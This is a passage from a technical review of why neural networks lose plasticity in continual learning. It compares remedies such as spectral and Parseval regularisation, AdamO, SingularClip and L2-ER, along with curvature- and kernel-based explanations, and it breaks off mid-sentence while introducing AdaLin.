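No finite network can have such an even kernel for every set of inputs. The rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of weights, so with more outputs to fit than weights, some directions are out of reach. Rosseau and colleagues therefore ask only for evenness on average, over inputs that favour no direction. In a space of many dimensions, random inputs of this kind are nearly perpendicular to one another. For a network with a single output, layer $l$ contributes

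$$K_l = (H_{l-1}H_{l-1}^\top) \odot (B_l B_l^\top)$$

to the kernel. The rows of $H_{l-1}$ are the layer's inputs for each example, the rows of $B_l$ are the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's preactivations, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each entry of $K_l$ is thus the similarity of two examples on their way into the layer, times the similarity of their error signals on the way back.

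If every layer preserves lengths and angles, neither factor becomes distorted. In a linear network with square orthogonal weights, $H_lH_l^\top$ equals $XX^\top$ at every layer, where the rows of $X$ are the original inputs. The whole kernel is then proportional to $XX^\top$, so its spectrum is as even as that of the inputs. This requires each layer to be an isometry, which is stricter than requiring the network as a whole to be one. If one layer stretches a direction tenfold and the next shrinks it tenfold, the two cancel in the overall Jacobian, but the signal between them is still distorted.

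Rosseau and colleagues aim only to stop any direction of the kernel from collapsing before the next task begins. They do not want the kernel to stay even during a task, because learning useful features means specialising it.

The argument has two weak points. The first is that real images favour some directions. Pixel values are never negative, so all images share a component, and this makes $XX^\top$ uneven even in a perfectly isometric network. The second is that the kernel is chosen to do best on the worst possible task, but real tasks may have enough in common that a kernel specialised by earlier ones is better. Wang and colleagues' experiments, described below, include cases where some training helped.

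### What the rank of the kernel predicts

According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), a randomly initialised network with far more weights than data has a full-rank kernel with probability one, but this is not guaranteed once training has changed the weights. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that the kernel's rank gradually declined as agents lost plasticity. Reducing churn, which is the change that training on one batch causes in the outputs for other inputs, helped prevent this decline. *SPHERE* uses the kernel to describe a similar loss in agents made of several expert subnetworks.

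But the kernel depends on the data as well as the weights, so a fall in its rank does not always mean that the weights are damaged. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that in a navigation task, the kernel's rank changed with the size of the room for every method, because an agent wandering in a larger room sees fewer distinct views. In a simulated running task, the rank depended mostly on how far the experimenters had shifted the observations, since large shifts saturate tanh units.

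Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures predict trainability in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They saved small networks at many points during continual training on a regression problem, then measured what fraction of the loss each one removed when trained on new tasks. The rank of the kernel identified the more trainable of two saved networks 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the effective rank of the features, 67% for the share of active units and 50% for guessing. On permuted digits, the effective rank of the features was right 86% of the time. In both problems, trainability rose quickly at first and then declined, so the fresh networks were not the most trainable.

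A measure that uses the new task's labels, based on the strength and reliability of its gradient, was right 99% of the time on the regression problem and 91% on permuted digits. Rank alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can learn one particular task. This does not refute the case for an even kernel, which is about being prepared for an unknown task.

Wang and colleagues also constructed a network that has high effective rank but learns nothing. With 100 inputs, its features have an effective rank of 98, and 98 of the kernel's eigenvalues are equal. Every hidden unit outputs zero for the other two inputs, which are the only ones with nonzero targets. Gradient descent never changes this network's weights, whereas it removes nearly all the loss in one step for a sufficiently wide random network. The example fits Rosseau and colleagues' argument, because the smallest eigenvalue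 is zero. Effective rank is only slightly lower when two directions are missing, even though a task may depend on those two.

### Why a fixed norm is not enough

The norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Layers with singular values (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) have the same squared norm, since $1 + 1 = 1.96 + 0.04 = 2$, but their condition numbers are 1 and 7. Normalize-and-Project, which restores each layer's initial norm, would not correct this difference, because rescaling (1.4, 0.2) by any factor leaves its condition number at 7.

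A limit on the largest singular value also allows uneven singular values. A limit of 1 rules out (1.4, 0.2) but allows (1, 0.2) and even (1, 0.0001). Spectral regularisation, Parseval regularisation and AdamO all control more than the norm, but only Parseval regularisation and AdamO control every singular value.

### Spectral regularisation

Lewandowski and colleagues start from how much gradients differ between examples. If the weights above a layer act strongly on only a few directions, the gradients it receives from different examples become nearly parallel, and the network cannot easily change its output for one example without changing its outputs for others. Weight growth makes this more likely when the largest singular value grows faster than the rest.

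Their penalty pulls the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of each weight matrix towards one and the biases towards zero:

$$\sum_l \left[\left(\sigma_1(W_l)^2 - 1\right)^2 + \|b_l\|^4\right].$$

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the strongest direction. A single round at each step estimates $\sigma_1$ with little computation. The researchers leave the smallest singular values alone because these stayed roughly constant in their networks. This finding conflicts with that of Kastner and colleagues, who observed weakening directions. Weight decay, which shrinks directions that gradients do not replenish, may explain part of the difference.

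The experiments used an 18-layer residual network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images, the data changed through new classes, swapped labels or permuted pixels. Spectral regularisation was among the best methods for accuracy on unseen images under all three kinds of change. Other methods, such as shrink and perturb (which shrinks the weights and adds noise), did well under some and badly under others. On random labels, the residual network without spectral regularisation lost trainability as its largest singular values grew. The penalty prevented both the growth and the loss of trainability, and it worked over a wider range of strengths than the other penalties.

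Spectral regularisation limited the network's capacity less than other regularisers did. Lewandowski and colleagues trained the residual network to convergence on a single set of random labels, using the regularisation strengths that had preserved trainability over many tasks. The network with spectral regularisation fitted the labels better than any other regularised version. In seven simulated control tasks with 16 gradient updates per time step, an agent with spectral regularisation roughly matched the final scores of one that periodically reset its whole network, and it learned substantially faster in five of the tasks. Every regulariser they tried did well on Continual ImageNet, so that benchmark gives no reason to prefer spectral regularisation.

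### Parseval regularisation

Parseval regularisation controls the full set of singular values by keeping the rows of each weight matrix perpendicular and equal in length. Chung and colleagues add the penalty

$$\lambda\,\|WW^\top - sI\|_F^2$$

for every layer except the last, where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the norm of the matrix. The entries of $WW^\top$ are the inner products of the rows, which are the incoming weights of the units. The penalty is zero when each row has squared length $s$ and is perpendicular to all the others, and all the singular values then equal $\sqrt{s}$.

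Their main test used MetaWorld, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or pressing a button. They chose 19 tasks that the standard agent could learn on its own and arranged them in 20 sequences of ten, with a million time steps per task. Parseval regularisation gave higher success rates than the standard agent, layer normalisation, shrink and perturb, or a penalty on distance from the initial weights. In a simpler navigation problem, where the goal moved every 40,000 steps, the agent with Parseval regularisation made progress on almost every task, while the others often got stuck at a success rate of zero. The reward in that problem guided the agent towards the goal at every step, so poor exploration probably doesn't explain these failures. The tests didn't compare the methods with a fresh agent on each task, so part of the advantage may be faster learning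 in general.

An ablation tested the penalty's two effects separately. One version normalised the rows first, so it controlled only the angles between them, while the other applied the penalty to each row on its own, so it controlled only their lengths. Both versions helped, but controlling angles helped more, and the full penalty worked best. Since controlling row lengths already prevents weight growth, this supports the view that the directions of the rows matter as well as their scale.

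As the theory predicts, the stable rank of the weights in 64-unit layers stayed near its maximum with the full penalty but dropped quickly in the other agents, often to below 10. Chung and colleagues also divided the units into groups and required rows to be perpendicular only within each group. With two groups, the stable rank fell to about 32, the number of rows in each group. Performance declined as the number of groups rose.

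The penalty helped with all five activation functions tested, most of all with tanh. It lengthened training by 1.8% to 11.4%, depending on the task.

### AdamO

Rosseau and colleagues use nearly the same penalty with a target of one. For the smaller of the two possible products, $W^\top W$ or $WW^\top$, it equals

$$R(W) = \sum_i \left(\sigma_i^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

For singular values (1, 0.2), this is 0.92, whereas the weight term of the spectral regulariser is zero. The difference from Parseval regularisation lies mainly in the optimiser. Adding the penalty to the loss would mix its gradient with the task gradient in Adam's running averages. The penalty would then distort the task updates, and the task gradients would change the strength of the penalty. AdamO keeps them apart. It computes Adam's rescaled gradient $a_t$ from the task alone and adds the penalty's gradient $r_t$ only afterwards,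 so that each step changes the weights by

$$-\eta\,(a_t + \lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$ again sets the strength of the penalty. By default the learning rate $\eta$ applies to both parts, but the penalty can also have a step size of its own. AdamW treats weight decay in the same way.

The penalty can revive dead units because it acts on the weights directly. If $w_i$ is the row of incoming weights of unit $i$, its gradient for that row is

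$$4\left[(\|w_i\|^2 - 1)\,w_i + \sum_{j \neq i}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,w_j\right].$$

A dead ReLU unit receives no gradient from the task, but it still receives one from the penalty whenever its weights overlap with those of another unit. In a layer with two non-negative inputs and no biases, a unit with weights $(0, -1)$ is dead. If training turns the weights of an active unit from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, the penalty pushes the dead unit towards the perpendicular direction $(0.6, -0.8)$, where it responds to inputs such as $(1, 0)$. But if the active unit turned to $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, the dead unit would move towards $(-0.6, -0.8)$ and stay dead. In the experiments, AdamO reduced the number of dormant units or slowed its increase compared with the other methods.

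The same penalty is less effective at restoring a direction that has already collapsed. Its gradient for a singular value $\sigma$ is $4\sigma(\sigma^2 - 1)$, which approaches zero as $\sigma$ does. When $\sigma$ is exactly zero, the penalty has no effect on it, so the penalty works best if it acts from the beginning.

Rosseau and colleagues tested AdamO on 1,000 tasks with permuted CIFAR-10 pixels, 200 tasks with random labels and 1,000 tasks with shuffled CIFAR-100 labels. It matched or outperformed Normalize-and-Project, L2 Init, spectral regularisation and resetting inactive units, though the margins were narrow on the shuffled labels. The scores for permuted pixels and shuffled labels measured accuracy on unseen images, so AdamO also improved generalisation. In reinforcement learning, an agent cycled 20 times through four miniature Atari games, with 15 million steps per game. A standard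 agent gradually lost its ability to learn, while agents with AdamO performed consistently. AdamO also did well in a small trial with a four-block transformer, at a learning rate where the ordinary versions deteriorated.

These networks all started from orthogonal weights. The version Rosseau and colleagues recommend combines AdamO with ReLU, and ReLU layers are not isometric even when their weights are orthogonal. The experiments are good evidence for keeping the weights' singular values evenly spread, but only indirect evidence that this helps by making the whole layer isometric.

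### The largest singular value or all of them

Kastner and colleagues separated the effects of large and small singular values more directly. Their method, SingularClip, computes the singular values of each layer at the end of every task, then raises any below $1/c$ to $1/c$ and lowers any above $c$ to $c$. With $c = 2$, each layer's condition number is at most 4 immediately after clipping. Clipping makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the singular values within these limits. FIRE, another recent method, periodically makes the weight matrices orthogonal.

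Raising only the small singular values worked about as badly as no intervention, because the weights kept growing. Lowering only the large ones helped a lot, and doing both helped more, so on these benchmarks preventing excessive growth matters more than strengthening the weak directions. The full method also did better than spectral regularisation and Normalize-and-Project on five continual-learning benchmarks. Some of those tasks lasted only 40 gradient steps, and the score was the average accuracy during training, so the results mainly reflect how quickly a network starts to learn.

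The condition number grows even with Muon, an optimiser that makes each update nearly orthogonal. On Continual ImageNet it grew more slowly than with Adam, but adding SingularClip still improved accuracy. The researchers attribute the growth to numerical error in Muon's approximate orthogonalisation. But exactly orthogonal updates can also add up to a matrix with uneven singular values.

### The objection that isometry limits what a network can express

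If every layer preserves lengths, the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs can be no farther apart than their inputs. A classifier may need to give very different answers to similar images, and this limit would prevent it from doing so. Exact length preservation also rules out nonlinearity in random networks with ordinary activation functions, which act on each unit separately.

The GroupSort activation function avoids the second problem by sorting preactivations instead of switching units off. It divides a layer's preactivations into groups and puts each group in decreasing order. With groups of two, a version called MaxMin, both $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ become $(3, -1)$. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so except at ties it preserves the length of every small change, and a layer with orthogonal weights remains isometric. The function is still nonlinear because the order depends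 on the input. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, because sorting $x$ together with a constant zero puts $\max(x, 0)$ in first place.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) that networks with GroupSort and orthonormal weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Multiplying the output by a constant $L$ gives functions that change up to $L$ times as fast, which is why Rosseau and colleagues leave the last layer unrestricted or regularise it more weakly. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Gradient descent did find good weights in Rosseau and colleagues' experiments, where networks with MaxMin and orthogonal weights did as well as unrestricted networks or better. Chung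 and colleagues provide slight independent support, since MaxMin was the only one of their five activation functions that clearly stood out without any penalty.

Chung and colleagues instead answer the objection by giving the network a little more freedom. After each regularised layer, they multiply every unit's preactivation by a learned number and add a learned offset. Alternatively, they multiply the network's inputs by one learned constant, which lets the output change faster everywhere. On MetaWorld, each addition improved the agent with Parseval regularisation but made the ordinary agent worse, so the benefit probably comes from relaxing the constraint.

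The learned multipliers also undo some of the control that the penalty provides. If $W$ is orthogonal, multiplying one unit's output by 3 and another's by 0.5 creates a layer with singular values of 3 and 0.5, and a condition number of 6. The agents tolerated this, and on these tasks some freedom of scale was worth having. Dividing the units into groups, which relaxed the orthogonality of the weights themselves and so gave their directions more freedom, brought no benefit.

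Keeping singular values even can hurt performance, most clearly when training causes little plasticity loss. Kastner and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks with different numbers of gradient updates per time step. The agent with clipped singular values performed worse than the ordinary agent when both made one update per step, but better when both made more updates, which cause more plasticity loss.

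## The view that the loss surface around the initial weights is what matters

Weight norms, dead units and singular values are properties of the network that affect training only through the loss surface, which gives the loss on the current task for every setting of the weights. Dead units make this surface flat along their incoming weights, large weights can make it steep, and small singular values weaken the gradients that reach earlier layers. Some researchers therefore treat all three as symptoms and argue that a fresh network is plastic because the loss surface of almost any new task is easy to descend from its initial weights. In their view, long training can move the weights to regions where descent is hard.

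This would explain why a symptom can appear without harm, as in the permuted-digit network that kept its plasticity with 91.3% of its first-layer units dead. It would also explain why treating a single symptom may fail. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* describes a leaky ReLU network that repeatedly learned new random labels for 1,280 MNIST images, trained with a penalty that kept the rank of its features high. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, the rank increased, but so did the error at the end of each task.

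The view is almost impossible to refute when stated this broadly, because any network that trains slowly must be on an unfavourable part of its loss surface. It becomes testable once researchers specify what makes a surface hard to descend. They have proposed too much curvature in a few directions, too little curvature in most directions, and conflict between the gradients of different examples.

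### Curvature and gradient interference

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. If $g$ is the gradient, a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one of them. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

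On a bowl-shaped surface, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Training is therefore unstable once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, so a single steep direction can limit the learning rate and slow progress in all the others. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the maximum sharpness (largest curvature) at which training is stable falls as the learning rate rises, which makes it hard to compare the sharpness of networks trained at different rates.

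Gradient interference concerns different examples within one task. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$. A small step that lowers this loss changes the loss on example $j$ by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$. Researchers usually divide out the lengths of the gradients and look at the cosine similarity

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

A negative value means improving the fit to one example worsens the fit to the other. A value near one means the two gradients are almost parallel, so the network can hardly adjust to one example without adjusting to the other in the same way.

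### A random walk from the same starting weights

Any movement away from carefully chosen initial weights might make a network harder to train, or gradient descent might move the weights in a particularly bad direction. To compare these possibilities, Lyle and colleagues (2023) started two copies of a network from the same random weights. They trained one copy with gradient descent and, at every step, gave the other a random Gaussian change of the same length as the first copy's update.

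The first copy learned to predict rewards. Given an image of a handwritten digit, it estimated the value of each of ten possible answers, with a reward of 1 for the right answer. Its targets also included future rewards as predicted by an older copy of itself. Replacing this older copy every 5,000 steps changed the targets, although the images stayed the same. The researchers used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512.

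To compare the two copies, they computed the Hessian for a probe task whose targets were each network's current outputs plus random noise. They used this task instead of the training loss because only one copy had trained on that loss. The Hessian indicates how easily a network could change its predictions in an arbitrary direction. They also computed the cosine similarities between the gradients of 512 examples.

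Sharpness increased in both copies, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent. Conflicting gradients appeared only in the copy that followed gradient descent.

Moving the weights away from their initial values therefore did some harm even when the direction was random, probably because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the weight vector and so make it longer. But gradient descent did more harm than random movement, so a fresh network's advantage doesn't come only from having undisturbed weights. Moving away from the initial weights also isn't always harmful overall, since accuracy on permuted digits rose over the first tasks before it fell.

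The comparison matched the length of each step but not how far each copy ended up from its starting weights. Random steps largely cancel out, so 10,000 of them carry the weights only about 100 step lengths from the start, whereas 10,000 steps in one direction would carry them 10,000. The gradient-trained copy may have ended up much farther away, which could account for some of its extra sharpness. The researchers measured the shape of the surface around each copy but not how quickly each copy could then learn.

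### Learning curves from successive checkpoints

A network might fail on a new task because it gets stuck in a poor local minimum, in which case its loss would fall quickly and then level off at a high value. Or it might descend too slowly to reach a good minimum, in which case the whole learning curve would be shallower.

Lyle and colleagues saved copies of a convolutional network at several points while it learned to predict rewards for CIFAR-10 images. To measure plasticity, they then trained the copies on rapidly varying sine targets. Copies from early in training quickly reached a low loss. Later copies had progressively shallower and more erratic loss curves, but the curves did not level off at higher plateaus. A gradient step sometimes raised the loss even on the batch used to compute it, as happens when a step overshoots on a sharply curved surface, and batches increasingly interfered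 with one another.

These networks had mainly become slow to train, but the probes lasted only 2,000 steps, and some of the later curves might have reached a higher plateau with more training.

The researchers then compared remedies in four architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer. After 100 rounds of 1,000 training steps, they measured how much the final loss on the probe targets had changed. Layer normalisation and two-hot encoding of the outputs preserved plasticity best. Researchers had expected both to smooth the loss surface. Two-hot encoding turns regression into classification by having the network assign probabilities to a grid of possible values. Resetting the last layer also helped. Weight decay, shrink and perturb, and resetting only the optimiser did not help, although the researchers tuned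 none of these methods extensively.

In convolutional networks, layer normalisation also prevented the rise in sharpness. It improved a standard agent's scores across 57 Atari games without further tuning. But layer normalisation also changes the preactivations and the effective learning rate, so the higher scores are only weak evidence that the smoother surface caused the improvement.

### Directions of curvature

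Sharpness describes only the steepest direction. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* instead attributes loss of plasticity to a fall in the number of directions with appreciable curvature. The researchers count how many of the Hessian's largest singular values are needed to exceed 99% of the sum of all the singular values. They do this at the start of each task, after the data have changed but before the weights have. This count is a different effective rank from the entropy-based one used for weights and features.

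A full Hessian has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so the researchers approximate it by $\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$. In a network small enough for an exact calculation, the approximation was accurate over the first few tasks and somewhat less accurate later, though it followed the overall trend. Strictly, the rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions among the examples' gradients, so it is closely related to gradient interference.

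On permuted MNIST, random-label MNIST, random-label CIFAR-10 and 500 tasks of Continual ImageNet, the number of curvature directions fell when networks with nonlinear activation functions lost plasticity, and stayed roughly constant when they did not. Penalties that kept the weights close to their initial values or distribution preserved both plasticity and curvature directions. Wider or deeper networks still lost plasticity, but later.

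The measure also helps explain why leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity even as their updates grew larger. Compared with ReLU networks, their gradients overlapped less with the few strongly curved directions that remained, so their weights could keep moving a long way in other directions without reducing the error. The researchers say they do not know why training removes directions of curvature.

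### Spectral collapse at the start of a task

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (ICML 2026) develops this explanation by estimating the Hessian's full spectrum of eigenvalues. On Continual ImageNet, a network trained in the ordinary way had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By the start of task 300, almost all had collapsed towards zero, leaving a few isolated large ones. Across tasks and methods, networks that started a task with more directions of appreciable curvature tended to finish it with higher test accuracy.

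The researchers derive a condition for success in a simplified ReLU network. They fix which units are active for each input, so the output is a linear function of the trainable weights. With squared error, the network's errors then shrink independently along each eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel. After $K$ steps, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ of the error remains along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. A direction counts as fast if this fraction is at most some chosen $\gamma$, which requires

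$$\lambda \geq \frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta K}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, 3,000 steps and $\gamma = 1/2$, the threshold is about 0.023. More than half of any error along a direction below this threshold remains at the end of the task. The number of directions above the threshold is called the $\epsilon$-rank.

Suppose the final loss, half the squared length of the error, must be at most $v$. If at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the starting error in slow directions remains after training, that part of the starting error can have a length of at most $\sqrt{2v}/\gamma$. For $v = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the final error can have a length of at most 0.1, so the limit is 0.2. Reaching the target loss therefore depends on where the error lies as well as on how many directions are fast. Wang and colleagues constructed a network with 98 equally strong directions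 out of 100, but it learned nothing because its whole error lay in the other two.

The kernel and the Hessian are closely connected. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $C$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, the main part of the Hessian is $J^\top C J$. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the weighted kernel $C^{1/2}JJ^\top C^{1/2}$. For squared error, $C$ is the identity matrix, so directions that are learned slowly under the kernel correspond to nearly flat directions in this part of the Hessian.

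When a classifier is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, $C$ depends on how confident the network's predictions are. With two classes it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This product is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A network that has just learned a task makes confident predictions, so it may start the next task on a flatter loss surface than a fresh network, whose predictions are still uncertain. In the researchers' experiment with the simplified network on permuted digits, the $\epsilon$-rank of the weighted kernel fell along with accuracy, while that of the unweighted kernel stayed roughly constant, so the collapse in that experiment must have come mainly from the predictions.

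Low curvature of this kind does not necessarily stop learning. When a network makes a confident wrong prediction, the loss has little curvature but a strong gradient, so gradient descent still makes steady progress. The theory is therefore more convincing for squared error than for the classification tasks in most of the experiments.

The proposed remedy, L2-ER, combines an L2 penalty on the weights with a reward for features of high effective rank. The reward is based on a standard approximation that splits a layer's part of the Hessian into two matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from its error signals. The rank of the approximated Hessian is the product of the two matrices' ranks, so doubling the rank of the input matrix would double it. The L2 penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, but this curvature only pulls the weights towards zero, so it cannot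 by itself help the network fit a new task.

L2-ER maintained plasticity on permuted digits, Continual ImageNet, CIFAR-100 with classes added over time, and a simulated ant-like robot whose friction with the ground changed every two million steps. Ordinary training and the rank reward alone lost plasticity on all four. Every other method failed on one of them. L2 alone failed on Continual ImageNet, and layer normalisation with L2 failed on permuted digits. Spectral regularisation and continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing little-used units, both failed on CIFAR-100.

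One run with the rank reward alone kept its plasticity on Continual ImageNet, and its eigenvalues stayed widely spread. This fits the explanation well, because the spectrum matched that run's outcome rather than the method's usual one. But L2-ER changes the weights and features as well as the curvature, so its success does not show which of them matters. The researchers describe their evidence that spectral collapse causes plasticity loss as empirical, and have not tested L2-ER on language models.

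The growing CIFAR-100 problem also shows how a low count of curvature directions can mislead. Over all 20 stages, the relation between curvature and performance was unclear. By the last stage, the network had already learned 95 of the 100 classes. It had few directions of curvature partly because it started close to a solution, where the Hessian normally has few large eigenvalues.

### Too steep in a few directions and too flat in most

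Researchers have thus blamed both excessive and insufficient curvature. Heat maps of the neural tangent kernel suggest how the same network can have both. Lyle and colleagues drew these maps for batches of 64 inputs in their 2024 study of the causes of plasticity loss. They compared a fresh network with three that had lost plasticity in different ways. The first was a ReLU network that had learned a series of random labels and accumulated dead units. The second was a leaky ReLU network that had also learned a series of random labels but had not accumulated dead units. The third had trained for a few hundred steps on regression targets with a large mean.

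In the fresh network, the gradients for different inputs were weakly related. In the other three, they were much more alike, and their lengths varied more from input to input. The ReLU network's kernel had blocks of similar inputs, and the leaky ReLU network's kernel had a milder form of this pattern. In the network trained on large targets, the kernel was close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix, so all the gradients shared one strong component. Each network is a single example, but together they support the idea that different kinds of damage to a network can cause the same kind of difficulty.

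The researchers found that adding a constant to fixed regression targets was enough to impair later learning, and that a larger constant did more damage. They argue that the same thing happened to the reward-predicting agents in their 2023 study, whose average target rose as they predicted more future reward. This effect may also explain why the two-hot encoding succeeded, since it lets a network represent large values without a strong common component in its features.

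A simple calculation connects the shared component to both complaints about curvature. Suppose the output gradient for each of 64 inputs is the sum of a common part of squared length $c$ and a private part of length one, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The kernel is $I + c\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. One of its eigenvalues is $1 + 64c$ and the other 63 equal one. If $c$ rises from 0 to 10, the largest eigenvalue rises from 1 to 641, and the cosine similarity between any two gradients rises from 0 to 0.91. The other eigenvalues stay at one, so each is now 1/641 of the largest.

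Relative size matters because the steepest direction limits the learning rate. With $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, the threshold for a fast direction becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}} \geq \frac{-\ln \gamma}{K}.$$

For 3,000 steps and $\gamma = 1/2$, any direction with less than about 1/4,300 of the largest curvature is slow. A direction can fall below this limit because its own curvature shrinks or because the largest curvature grows. The 99% count of curvature directions can also fall for either reason. A Hessian with 100 eigenvalues of 1 has a count of 100, but if one of them grows to 10,000, the count drops to 1.

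With a fixed learning rate, as in many benchmarks, excessive sharpness makes steps overshoot, while training makes little progress along flat directions even when it is stable. Removing the sharpness therefore leaves learning along the flat directions as slow as before. *SingularClip* identifies a similar weakness in limiting a layer's largest singular value, which does not stop the others from shrinking.

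### Attempts to flatten the surface

If sharpness causes plasticity loss, methods that steer training towards flatter regions should reduce that loss. Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, tested two such methods on small ReLU networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers the highest loss within a small radius of the current weights, and a gradient-norm penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss. Neither significantly reduced plasticity loss over 100 permuted-digit tasks or 45 tasks that required telling two digits apart. With a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy on permuted digits fell by an average of 0.0003 per task under plain SGD and 0.0042 under sharpness-aware minimisation. Koster and Kukla suggest that the link between sharpness and plasticity may not be causal.

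Their test was weak because plain SGD lost hardly any accuracy on these short sequences, which left little for a remedy to prevent. Both methods also flatten the loss surface of the current task, while plasticity depends on the loss surface of the next task at the same weights. Koster and Kukla did not measure whether the next task's surface became flatter.

Lyle and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2024 with networks that already had layer normalisation. They tried a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, a penalty that kept some features near their initial values, and Shampoo, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature. Each helped somewhat on some tasks, but none consistently beat the simpler combination of layer normalisation and L2 regularisation.

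The Atari results from 2023 are harder to reconcile with this view. Lyle and colleagues saw no obvious relation between the eigenvalues of the Hessian and an agent's performance across the 57 games. In several games, the gradients for different inputs started almost parallel and became more independent during training, so in this respect the fresh network had the less favourable surface. In Freeway, the gradients became more independent in every run that made progress and stayed nearly parallel in every run that failed. The researchers leave open whether parallel gradients cause an agent to stall or are a symptom of it.

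## Whether any single property causes plasticity

Weight growth, dead units, uneven singular values and a difficult loss surface often appear together, so a correlation between any one of them and a loss of plasticity is weak evidence that it is the cause. Better evidence comes from settings where one occurs without the others, or from experiments that deliberately alter one property.

### The study of 128 agents

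In their 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues tested four proposed causes: the norm of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units. They trained 128 agents to predict rewards for labelling images, varying the images (MNIST or CIFAR-10), the reward rule, the optimiser and the random seed. One rule rewarded the agent for naming an image's true class, and another for naming a randomly assigned class. Under the third, a right answer led to an image of the next class, a wrong answer led to an image of a random class, and only a right answer on the last class earned a reward. The researchers measured plasticity with their rapidly varying sine targets.

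Weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units each correlated positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. Larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss when the agents saw CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less when they saw MNIST digits. The sign of the correlation also depended on the images for weight rank, and on the reward rule for feature rank and inactive units. The correlations were all weak, and many settings showed none.

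Lyle and colleagues concluded that none of these properties alone can account for plasticity loss, and the results support this. They also argued, incorrectly, that a true cause should correlate with its effect in the same direction everywhere, so a property whose correlation changes sign cannot be a cause.

### Why a cause can correlate either way

Suppose that plasticity loss equals the weight norm plus ten times the share of dead units, so that weight growth and dead units both do harm. Among networks with no dead units, those with larger weights lose more plasticity. A network with a norm of 2 and no dead units, for example, has a loss of 2. Another network has a norm of only 1, because half its units died early and stopped its weights from growing, but its loss is 6. The network with smaller weights loses more plasticity, even though weight growth does harm in both networks.

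If a property affects plasticity, its correlation with plasticity need only keep the same sign when the other causes are held fixed, and the 128 agents could differ in all four quantities at once. The researchers varied the images, rewards and optimisers, but never directly varied the norm or the ranks. By 2024, Lyle and colleagues had themselves accepted that weight growth can cause plasticity loss even if the two are not monotonically related. *Load Balancing Neurons* adds that weight decay keeps shrinking a dormant unit's weights because no gradient opposes it. In networks with the same architecture and decay, a small norm may just mean that much of the network is inactive.

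Counts of inactive units can also mislead, because they don't show where the units are. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites a study of agents with widened networks, in which a large share of the dormant units were in the single layer that receives the image encoder's output. When Nakatsuka and Kubo capped the norm of each unit's weights on Continual ImageNet, the share of dead units in the last hidden layer fell from 90.0% to 71.3%, but more units died in the layers below.

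The effect of that cap also varied between settings, even though the researchers were now changing the norm itself. The cap kept the ELU network learning on random-label CIFAR-10, but a ReLU network stayed near chance there, at 11.3%. On Continual ImageNet, the gap to a network trained from scratch was 28.2 points without the cap and 6.8 with it. On 5+1 CIFAR, which uses real labels, the cap made the ELU network 2.0 points worse. Nakatsuka and Kubo had predicted that the effect would depend only on the activation function, but the 5+1 CIFAR result contradicted this. Weight growth is evidently a cause of plasticity loss in some networks, but how much it matters depends on both the activation function and the task.

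### Networks that stay plastic while their weights grow

Networks without activation functions, known as deep linear networks, keep learning new tasks. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* describes AdaLin, a method that borrows some of this linearity. It gives unit $i$ the activation function

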